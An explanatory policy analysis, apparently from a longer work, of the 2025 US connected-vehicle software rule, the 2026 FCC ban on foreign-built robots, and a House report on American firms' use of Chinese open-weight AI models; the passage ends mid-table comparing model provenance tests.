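The United States has tried to keep some foreign software out of products, starting with cars. A rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 bars carmakers from selling new cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027. It also bars companies from importing certain Chinese or Russian hardware, starting with model year 2030. Because the rule is about national security, it restricts software based on who made it, regardless of how well it works. The later American ban on new foreign-built robots borrows from this rule.

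### Which systems and companies the rule covers

The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule and enforces it. According to the eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online copy of the text, it applies to road vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) that communicate wirelessly, which means nearly every new passenger car. The example robot is outside it, because the German company did not build the robot for public roads. Two systems inside the car matter:

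- The vehicle connectivity system exchanges radio signals above 450 megahertz, for example over mobile networks, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Sensors such as cameras and lidar don't count, and neither do radios that only receive, such as GPS.
- The automated driving system can do all of the driving for a sustained period. Bureau staff (Abbatiello, Gevarter and Zeng, in *Connected Vehicles Final Rule*) equate this with Level 3 and above on the industry's scale. Driver assistance that needs constant attention, like the Autopilot system in the *Benavides* crash, is below that level.

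| What the rule bans | Who must obey | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Importers | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
| Importing or selling new cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated-driving software | Carmakers and car importers | Model year 2027 |
| Selling new cars with any such hardware or software, whoever made it | Carmakers with a Chinese or Russian link | Model year 2027 |

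The last ban shuts out Chinese brands almost completely, since a modern car without a connectivity system hardly exists.

A company has a Chinese or Russian link if it is incorporated in either country or has its headquarters or main place of business there. It also has one if Chinese or Russian interests can decide its important affairs, even if they never do. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats or a contract. The rule sets no percentage, unlike Anthropic's 50% test for its customers. The nationality of a supplier's employees does not create a link by itself, so an American firm can have Chinese engineers write its code in California.

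Carmakers got three more model years for hardware than for software because hardware takes longer to replace. Researchers at the Rhodium Group expect the hardware ban to be harder to meet, according to *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. CTA, a trade group for electronics companies, warned in 2024 that even 2030 might be too soon for some importers to vet their suppliers and find new ones.

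### What a carmaker must do

All the duties fall on American companies and the American arms of foreign ones. A Chinese supplier breaks no rule by offering its software. This puts the burden where the government can enforce it, and the carmaker has to go through these steps:

1. Trace the software. The carmaker, or a firm it hires, must hold records that identify the author and supplier of every proprietary addition to the covered software. The carmaker must also do everything possible, for example through contracts, to make suppliers hand over documents when the Bureau requests them.
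2. File a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. In it the carmaker certifies that no company with a Chinese or Russian link designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software. The carmaker does not have to wait for a reply. Software in which no foreigner has an interest needs no declaration.
3. Keep the records for ten years, and correct a misleading declaration within 60 days of discovering the error.
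4. If the software does have a Chinese or Russian link, apply for a specific authorization and wait. The Bureau aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer. It may attach conditions, such as outside audits or limits on technical work with Chinese companies.

A carmaker that isn't sure whether the rule applies can request an advisory opinion, which the Bureau should give within 60 days.

The bans cover only companies that act "knowingly", but the definition includes knowing that a violation is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A carmaker that never asks its supplier where a model came from is therefore poorly protected. Under the emergency powers law behind the rule, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

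These records show where the software came from but not whether it works, and the rule does not compensate anyone injured by a car.

### Whether a voice assistant is covered software

Suppose a carmaker wants to run the voice assistant in its 2027 cars on a Chinese open-weight model. The rule covers software that runs on "the primary processing unit or units of an item" that directly enables connectivity or automated driving. As worded, the item has to enable the connection, so an assistant that plays no part in radio communication may be covered if it shares a processor with software that does.

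ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, a law firm's summary of the Bureau's answers to common questions, reports that an infotainment system is probably covered if it contains Bluetooth or Wi-Fi modules, but that parts used only for entertainment are not. The answers help a little, but it is still hard to tell whether the rule covers an assistant that turns on the heating and reads out messages.

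The choice of chip may also matter. In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked the Bureau to define "primary processing unit" and suggested that it mean a processor set up to run an operating system. Large models often run on a separate accelerator chip, which would not have met that definition. The final rule does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an accelerator counts.

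If the car only sends recordings to a model on a server, the model's weights are not in the car. Read literally, the rule then covers the program that sends the recordings but not the Chinese model that receives them, which is a strange result for a rule meant to stop data from reaching China.

### The open-source exclusion and three models

If the assistant runs in the car and is covered by the ban, the carmaker's best hope is the exclusion for open-source software, which applies if the "human-readable source code is available in its entirety" for anyone to use, study, change and pass on. The exclusion does not apply if somebody has "modified [the software] for proprietary purposes and not redistributed or shared" it.

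The 2024 proposal, reproduced in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Seeks Comments on a Proposed Rule* (2024), required that the source code be accessible and that anyone be able to contribute to the software. The final rule dropped the second condition, which few model developers could have met. But it added that the source code must be "human-readable", a condition that also keeps model weights out of the definition of source code in the EU's Machinery Regulation.

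The wording of the rule and the official explanation of it both suggest that a carmaker needs an authorization to use an unmodified Chinese model. The carmaker could object that weights are the form in which people study and change a model, and that an Apache 2.0 licence lets everybody do so. But the official explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), points out that a driving system can include a neural network, that no single line of code determines what such a system does, and that buyers probably don't know all the data behind it. The Bureau regards this opacity as an opening for poisoned data, and publishing the weights doesn't remove the opacity.

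The carmaker might also argue that a model's weights are only information. The emergency powers law does not let the government ban imports of "information or informational materials", but the Bureau limits that phrase to expressive works such as films and publications. The Bureau would probably treat a model that operates a car as functional software.

If a carmaker fine-tunes an open model for its own business and keeps the result private, the open-source exclusion does not apply, even if weights can count as source code. This limit on the exclusion was probably meant for companies that add secret code to open software and then claim that the whole is open. But it applies to anyone who changes the model, including an American carmaker that taught it the names of its own dashboard controls. The carmaker could restore the exclusion by publishing its fine-tuned weights, although this would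 change nothing in the car and would help its competitors.

Software that loses the exclusion is still banned only if it has a Chinese or Russian link. The carmaker could point out that its records must name the suppliers of proprietary additions, and that they are all American. The Bureau could answer that a Chinese company still designed and developed the base model. The rule does not specify how much Chinese work would trigger the ban. Mema, an association of parts suppliers, asked in 2024 whether "a single line of code" would be enough.

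Suppose an American supplier trains a Chinese model further, renames it and sells it to a carmaker. If the supplier publishes the new weights, the carmaker can try to argue that they are open source. If the supplier keeps them private, the carmaker has to argue that the model has become American. The American rule has no equivalent of the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. Further training can also change numbers throughout the file, so nobody can separate a Chinese part from an American part. The carmaker may not even know what the base model is, just as Figure's customers could not have learned this from its *Helix* announcement. The carmaker would be wise to ask, given how the rule defines "knowingly".

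The date of the model may matter more than any of this. The rule excludes software components made or supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no company linked to a foreign adversary maintains or alters them afterwards. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, old software that a foreign supplier delivers after that date is still covered by the rule. A carmaker that downloaded Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 2025 and kept its copy could therefore probably use it, even after fine-tuning it itself. If Alibaba later published a corrected version, installing it would end the exclusion, so the carmaker would have a reason to keep a model with known faults.

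*Connected Vehicles*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's public overview, repeats the definition of open-source software but does not mention model weights. A carmaker that wants certainty has to request an advisory opinion about its own car. The Bureau may publish such opinions, and one on open weights would help the whole industry.

### How carmakers have complied

Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it at the factory in China where the car is built, and it told Reuters that it needs authorization for this. The Bureau's published answers support this, since assembly, packing and testing may count as manufacturing or supplying. If installing American software in a Chinese factory creates a link to China, a model trained in China very likely has one too.

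Ford expected to begin importing the 2027 Nautilus in January 2027. On 1 December 2026, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) listed Ford among the carmakers that had requested authorization. Volvo Cars, which the Chinese group Geely controls, announced in May 2026 that it had received one, though its cars must still meet the rule's other requirements. Polestar, another Geely company, and General Motors, which builds the Buick Envision in China, would not tell Reuters whether they had applied. The Bureau keeps its decisions secret, so outsiders cannot count or compare them.

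Other companies have moved production or changed suppliers. General Motors will build the Envision in Kansas from 2028 and has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their own supply chains by 2027. The tyre maker Pirelli warned that the rule could exclude one of its products because it has a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli decided to make the product in the United States. None of the companies in the Reuters report gave a figure for the cost of these changes.

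The Bureau has also issued general authorizations, which any eligible company can use without applying. One allows limited testing, display and repair. Another, from June 2026, creates a registry of approved suppliers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* explains that suppliers can now apply for approval themselves, and that carmakers may then use the listed products without a specific authorization. The Bureau can remove a supplier at any time.

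The registry suits a parts maker that wants to keep its American customers, but the developer of a free model has little reason to register.

### The security argument and its critics

The Bureau fears that Chinese or Russian authorities could collect data from American cars or interfere with them remotely. A connected car records where it goes and may film its surroundings. Data from many cars could reveal how police or military fleets move, and disabling cars in traffic could block roads. Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services and keep that help secret. China also requires companies to report security weaknesses to the authorities before fixing them, which gives the state a supply of flaws it could exploit.

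Some of this reasoning applies poorly to a downloaded model, because its developer gets no data from the car and cannot update the weights. The risk of a backdoor remains. How secure Chinese models are is a separate question from where they come from.

One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies would avoid causing a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks are in the future but replied that a government might still decide that the strategic benefit was worth a conflict. That is a fair reason to act early, since a car stays on the road for many years. The Bureau's examples are less convincing. Researchers unlocked acceleration and other functions in one car by tampering with its processor. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malware in an American company's software updates, which reached more than 18,000 users. That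 case shows how dangerous updates can be, but a ban on Russian suppliers would not have prevented it.

*Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report, cites analysts who say the rule disrupts American carmakers' plans and adds costs. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the cases of Ford and General Motors support the point. The Bureau reduced the burden before the rule took effect. It had considered regulating six vehicle systems, including battery management and driver assistance, and kept two. It also left out lidar, despite recognising a security risk, because lidar sensors rarely communicate with the outside world on their own.

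Critics can also find signs of trade protection. Chinese carmakers may not sell connected cars in America even if all the software is American, and the Bureau emphasizes subsidies and their growing share of world production in its case against them. The Bureau answers that a carmaker has access to every system in its cars, whoever wrote the software, and that a larger industry creates more ways into the American market. Volvo's authorization suggests that Chinese ownership alone does not always prevent approval. *Cybersecurity Score*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, rated the proposed rule positive for security. But as long as the Bureau's decisions are secret, nobody outside it can check whether it treats similar companies alike.

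### Trucks, used cars and the next law

The Bureau announced in January 2025 that it would propose a separate rule for trucks and buses. In July 2026 the connected-vehicle rule still excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

Congress may go further. By July 2026, bills before it contained ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026). On 4 December, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on a draft that would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and phase in its bans from January 2027. The draft also covers resale, whereas the current rule applies only to new cars.

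## The American ban on new foreign-built robots

On 28 July 2026 the United States stopped admitting new models of foreign-built mobile robots to its market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, put them on its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. The ban depends on where a robot is built and what its parts cost, whereas the rule for cars depends on who wrote the software. An American-built robot can therefore run a Chinese AI model, while the German company's robot is barred even if it runs an American one.

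### How a radio regulator came to ban robots

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, because they give off radio energy, by design or not. The FCC may not authorize new equipment on the Covered List. The list began in March 2021 with products from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since December 2025 it has also included categories of foreign-built equipment from any company, starting with drones and consumer routers.

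National security agencies decide what goes on the list. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC must add equipment that they find too risky. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination on robots on 27 July, and the FCC added them to the list the next day. Carmakers could comment on a draft of their rule and had time to adapt, but the robot ban took effect immediately.

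The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives the agencies' two reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and networked robots create a cybersecurity risk. Attackers could use a robot's data to spy on Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three incidents that the agencies cited:

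- In early 2026 somebody found a flaw that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live camera pictures and maps of homes.
- In September 2025 researchers showed how an attacker could take over a robot and use it to search for others nearby. Press reports said the flaw affected robots from the Chinese company Unitree.
- An April 2025 report identified a possible backdoor in foreign four-legged robots that gave remote access to the camera and full control.

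All three concern remote access. None involves a learned model that misjudges what it sees, which is how the example robot injures a worker.

The ban applies only to new models. Shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorized before 28 July, and owners can keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Models not authorized before then are barred, even if units were already in a warehouse. The ban doesn't affect sales to federal agencies, though other purchasing rules may restrict those.

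### Which robots are covered

Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the definition. A covered robot is a mobile machine that meets four conditions:

1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from its operator, following commands or responding to its sensors.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
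4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

The definition of software includes firmware and AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or on a server, so both versions of the example robot are covered. The agencies presumably mentioned weights to prevent manufacturers from arguing that a neural network isn't software.

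The FCC has confirmed that the ban covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the definition, and on 20 August it added that warehouse vehicles following fixed paths may be covered too. The ban excludes connected vehicles of any weight, rail vehicles, drones (which have their own entry on the list), underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed robots. Siemens' bag-packing arms would be outside the ban if they are bolted down, and Kumma would be outside it because it can't walk.

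The network condition may leave a way out for robots with open-weight models. Such a robot can run its model entirely on board, so its maker could sell it without a fast connection, perhaps with a slow radio link for an emergency stop and updates by memory card. As written, the ban doesn't cover that robot, wherever it was built. A robot that relies on a model on a distant server can't easily do without the connection. Many factories would refuse a robot that couldn't send them its pictures, but a robot that never joins a network is also much harder to hijack.

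### The parts test

A covered robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test for a domestic product under the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. It must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up enough of the total cost of its components:

$$\frac{\text{cost of US components}}{\text{cost of all components}} > 65\%$$

The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered in 2029 or later. K&L Gates, describing the FCC's published answers, gives 70%, but other law firms cite the purchasing regulation for 75%.

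This test does not depend on who trained the model. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance" even though the definition mentions model weights.

Suppose the example robot contains $10,000 of components, and the German company considers building a new model in Texas:

| Version | Built in | US share of component cost | Can it get FCC authorization without special approval? |
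|---|---|---|---|
| Free Chinese weights | Germany | Irrelevant | No |
| American model through an API | Germany | Irrelevant | No |
| American model, $6,000 of US parts, $4,000 of German parts | Texas | 60% | No |
| Free Chinese weights, $6,600 of US parts, $3,400 of Chinese parts | Texas | 66% | Yes, for delivery through 2028 |
| The same robot, as a new model in 2029 | Texas | 66% | No |

The third and fourth rows are hard to defend on security grounds. The robot with German parts and an American model fails, while the one with Chinese parts and a Chinese model passes. Sidley points out that the military's purchasing rules credit parts from treaty partners, which include Germany, but the FCC's test does not.

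The ban doesn't depend on who owns the company. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot Spot, belongs mainly to the South Korean group Hyundai, but its new models can pass if it builds them in America with enough American parts. An American company's new models are barred if it builds them abroad.

It is less clear what happens to a robot authorized in 2027 with a 66% share and still on sale in 2029. The FCC doesn't withdraw existing authorizations when it adds equipment to the list, so the company could probably keep selling it. But the robot might then count as foreign-produced, which could restrict later changes to it.

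### Off-the-shelf robots and the cost of software

When an American agency buys an off-the-shelf commercial product, the purchasing rules waive the parts test, and only the place of manufacture matters. If the same waiver applied to the robot ban, a company could import a complete set of Chinese parts, assemble the robots in Texas and sell them freely, as long as the assembly counted as manufacturing.

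This reading is probably wrong. The waiver concerns government purchases, and an application to the FCC is not a purchase. An off-the-shelf product must also have sold in substantial quantities on the commercial market, which a new model waiting for authorization can't have done. Sidley, Crowell & Moring and K&L Gates all describe the percentage without mentioning an exception. The FCC does not appear to have addressed the point. A company would take a considerable risk by relying on the waiver, because every applicant must certify that its product is not covered, and Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns that a false certification can lead the FCC to revoke existing authorizations.

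The FCC also doesn't appear to have explained whether software counts as a component. The purchasing rules define a component as an article, material or supply that goes directly into the product, which describes a motor more clearly than it does software. The answer doesn't matter for free model weights, which add nothing to the American or total component cost, but it could decide the result for paid software. If the Texas robot's Chinese model cost $400 per robot and counted as a foreign component, the American share would fall from 66% to 63.5% ($6,600 of $10,400), and the robot would fail. If the company paid an American developer the same $400, the share would rise to 67.3%.

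A company with too few American parts could use software to pass. If $6,400 of a robot's $10,000 in parts is American, its share is 64%, just short of passing, but adding a $400 American software licence would raise it to 65.4%. If the FCC accepted that calculation, robot makers would have a reason to buy expensive American software or to put a high price on their own. It would be simpler to leave software out of the fraction and, if the government is worried about Chinese models, to regulate them directly.

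### Approval from the Department of War

A foreign-built robot can still reach the American market if the Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025, grants it a "conditional approval". For drones and routers, the Department of Homeland Security can also grant one.

The applicant must describe its ownership and management, list every component with its country of origin, and state where the design and onboard software come from. It must also commit to moving production to the United States, with figures for investment, new jobs and factory space. A named officer must oversee the plan, and the company must report on its progress every quarter. Sidley adds that the Department's decisions are final, and that the Department can withdraw an approval and permanently bar the company from applying again.

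The origin of the model therefore matters to the German company, though it wouldn't matter to a competitor in Texas using the same model. The German company would have to tell the Department of War that its robot runs on weights from China. If engineers in Germany have fine-tuned a Chinese base model, it isn't obvious which country of origin to give. Because an officer of the company has to certify the application, the safest answer is to disclose both the Chinese base model and the German fine-tuning. Nothing published so far shows how much the model's origin matters to the Department.

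Applications close on 1 January 2028. After that, unless the government extends the deadline, a company that missed it can sell new models only if it builds them in America with enough American parts. A large manufacturer may find an American factory worthwhile anyway, but a robot maker with twenty employees would have to promise one before knowing whether American customers want its robot.

The first approvals came on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the ban, for four robotic lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) names the models but doesn't explain why they passed. It gives no end date for the mower approvals, while the router approvals in the same notice expire in March 2028. *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), published by the trade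 site Vacuum Wars, presents the decision as proof that the process works, but cautions that it guarantees nothing for Chinese vacuum brands such as Roborock and Ecovacs. A Swedish company's mowers are a fairly easy case, and a walking robot with cameras and a Chinese model would be a better test of the process.

### Updates to robots already in use

The FCC normally lets manufacturers make minor changes to an authorized device without a new authorization. Since December 2025, its rules have not allowed this for equipment on the Covered List, even if the equipment was authorized before it was listed. Without an exception, every foreign-built robot already in American homes and factories would have lost its security updates on 28 July.

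The same day, the FCC's engineering office issued its *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026), which allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029, including those that fix security flaws or keep the device working. The waiver doesn't mention model weights, but the definition of a covered robot treats them as software. If the FCC authorized the German company's first robot in 2025, the company can probably send American customers new weights that make the robot better at recognising crouching workers. An update that teaches the robot to open doors would be harder to justify.

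This waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, which is a problem for safety because the cheapest precaution may be a new part, like the laser scanner in the earlier example. Manufacturers may be able to petition for a separate hardware waiver. Cooley explains that the change should not improve the robot's performance, alter its functions, create a distinct model, or replace an American part with a foreign one. These conditions suit a company replacing a discontinued chip, but a company adding a scanner to make its robot stop for people would struggle to show that it isn't altering the robot's functions. It might have to retrain the model instead, or ask the factory to put up barriers.

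The American chipmaker Intel ran into the hardware problem first. It asked the FCC for a waiver for automated guided vehicles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*. Intel worried that its machines would not receive equipment updates and that this would hurt US chip production (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). On 22 October the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid "potential disruptions" in chip manufacturing for Intel's customers (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*).

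The waiver was narrower than the headlines suggested. *Covered List Roundup*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that it permits hardware changes to a robot the FCC had already authorized, and that it was the first such waiver for robots. Wiley expects the FCC to consider more of these requests while it works on permanent rules for older equipment. Intel could cite the national importance of chips, but a bakery with three foreign delivery robots has no comparable argument.

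Unless the FCC extends the software waiver, updates for the older robots will stop in 2029, and a company that finds a dangerous fault in its model after that may not be allowed to fix it in those robots. An extension seems likely, since the FCC has already moved the deadline for drones from 2027 to 2029.

### The case for the ban and the objections

The best argument for the ban is its timing. American factories still have few advanced robots, so keeping out the next generation is far cheaper than replacing it later. Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to help American telephone companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment they had already installed. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, makes this comparison with telecoms equipment. It also openly describes the ban as industrial policy that gives American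 manufacturers a protected market.

Those manufacturers agree. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supportive statements, Boston Dynamics praises the agency for supporting the domestic robotics industry, and the chief executive of Standard Bots, an American robot maker, welcomes the end of unfair competition from robots with foreign subsidies. Both companies stand to gain from the ban, so their support is weak evidence for it, though they may still be right about the risks.

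The incidents that the agencies cited show that some foreign robots had badly protected connections, but building robots in the United States doesn't fix that problem. The parts test doesn't check security, so an American-built robot can pass it with the same Bluetooth flaw or a backdoor hidden in downloaded model weights. K&L Gates observes that the approval process for foreign robots also looks more like a commitment to move manufacturing than a technical security audit.

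The other stated risk, dependence on foreign supply, explains the design better. A war or trade dispute could cut off robots and spare parts from any foreign country. But German suppliers are much less likely than Chinese ones to stop deliveries for political reasons, and the ban treats them alike. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the ban is formally neutral between countries but widely understood to target China. Exempting trusted countries would have been cheaper for American buyers but would have given American manufacturers less protection.

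The process itself is a burden for foreign companies, which have to give a military department their parts lists and investment plans. K&L Gates warns that backlogs after earlier listings have delayed products by months.

When the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, before it listed robots, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. China also requires licences for some robot exports.

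The ban may make it easier for injured workers to sue robot manufacturers, although it was not designed to. If more robots are built in American factories, a worker in Texas can sue the manufacturer in an American court and avoid the jurisdiction problems of *Nicastro*. The developer of a Chinese model inside the robot would be as hard to sue as before.

### Chinese parts and the next proposals

A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October 2026, applies to some products wherever they are built. Under the rule, the FCC denies authorization to a device that contains a "logic-bearing" hardware component, such as a processor, from a company on the Covered List, if that company could not get the same device authorized itself. Within days the FCC blocked two products that contained components from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. Wiley's lawyers note that no central list names the companies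 whose components trigger the rule, which makes it hard for manufacturers to check their suppliers.

Because the rule is limited to hardware, it doesn't appear to cover model weights. Huawei has published open-weight models, including one with seven billion weights. A Texas company could apparently run that model on an American chip without breaking the component rule, although the robot might lose its authorization if it also contained a Huawei chip. The FCC can act against software if the security agencies tell it to, as it did in 2024 when it added antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky to the Covered List.

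The FCC has also proposed requiring manufacturers to disclose what hardware and software their products contain. A complete software list could show regulators which AI model a robot contains. Another proposal would cut the number of foreign-built robots that a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. The German company could still test its robot in a few American factories, but it could no longer run a trial with 500 robots, the fleet size in the earlier example.

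## Chinese open-weight models in American products

The FCC's ban keeps the German company's next robot out of the United States but does not bar the Chinese model inside it. Some members of Congress want to restrict the models themselves. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 non-binding recommendations include keeping such models out of federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure.

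### What the House committees found

Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Garbarino chairs the Committee on Homeland Security. The committees opened their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and extended it in July to the delivery company DoorDash, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The news site Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on a reading of roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation in them that any of the companies had broken the law.

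Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures don't include their use of these models. Anysphere sells Composer 2 as its own model but built it on a base model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model.

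The chairs reach five conclusions:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their price, adaptability and performance, and no American open-weight model offers the same combination.
3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to collecting answers from American models and training on them.
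4. Beijing promotes open releases deliberately, to make other countries dependent.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave.

In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner compare Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove. They expect the models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

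DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a robot's model is closer to the difficult case, because the German company would have to fine-tune a new model, repeat its tests around people and revise its risk assessment.

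Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main recommendations. Besides the bars on federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, they include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, with a narrow waiver process.

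The rule's effect would depend heavily on how lawmakers define contract work. If it means only what a company delivers to the government, a contractor could keep using the example robot to inspect pipes in its factory. If it means every tool the contractor uses, a Texas factory making brake pads for army trucks would have to stop using the robot. Lawmakers would face a similar question about infrastructure, since a robot that reads gauges at a waterworks is much less dangerous than one that also opens valves.

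### Bans in force and bans proposed

In a 2025 report on DeepSeek's chatbot, Moolenaar's committee recommended that Congress prohibit federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, according to CyberScoop. That June he and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would have a federal council publish a list of AI developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exemption, such as one for research or testing. The chairs were still asking for a bar on federal use in November 2026. The bill lapses if Congress hasn't passed it by January 2027.

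The defence authorisation act for 2026 already sets a narrower ban for the military. It orders the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within weeks. Texas later extended its ban to other Chinese companies, including Alibaba. These rules cover the states' own devices and networks, and mostly address the concern that apps send data to China. A private factory in Texas can still use a robot that runs Alibaba's Qwen model, though a state agency might not be able to.

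### How far the models have spread

Bot Mutiny reports the committees' main figure, that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, which runs the largest such repository, had put the Chinese share at 17% for the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share. Different counting methods may explain part of the increase. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, because a company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times, while Airbnb needs only one copy to handle 80,000 exchanges a day.

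In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January. But capable Chinese models aren't always widely downloaded. CAISI found that a month after its release in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

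Derivative models, which others make by training a base model further, are better evidence of what developers build on. Stanford researchers found that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from Chinese base models. That figure counts each derivative once, whether it is a student's experiment or a model running in a thousand robots.

A third measure is share of use. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, counts the tokens each one processes. Its 2025 study found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of tokens on average over a year and nearly 30% in some weeks. By March 2026 Chinese models dominated its rankings, according to TelecomLive's *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, a summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). OpenRouter's customers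 are mostly developers who compare prices. Its figures don't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run their own copies of models, as Airbnb does.

Price helps explain the growth. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, the model was about eight months behind the leading American models but more cost-efficient than the cheapest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It cost up to 53% less, though on one benchmark it cost 41% more. In CAISI's 2025 tests, by contrast, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.

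### From Qwen to NVIDIA to a robot

No such count exists for robots, but NVIDIA's technical documents show the origins of one family of models. In 2025, NVIDIA published Cosmos-Reason1, a model for reasoning about physical scenes. NVIDIA built the version with seven billion weights by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. It built a larger version, with 56 billion weights, from one of its own models.

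Cosmos-Reason2, the successor, is based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA built the smallest version, with about two billion weights, into GR00T N1.7, added a part that outputs movements, and trained the combined model on demonstrations. A robot maker that adopts GR00T then fine-tunes it for its own machine. By that point, NVIDIA has trained Alibaba's weights twice and the robot maker has trained them again, and the file carries NVIDIA's name.

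Whether such a model is still Chinese depends on the test:

| Test | Anysphere's Composer 2 | A robot running GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the original base model? | Moonshot, Chinese | Alibaba, Chinese |
| Who did most of the computing? | Anysphere, American | Probably Alibaba |
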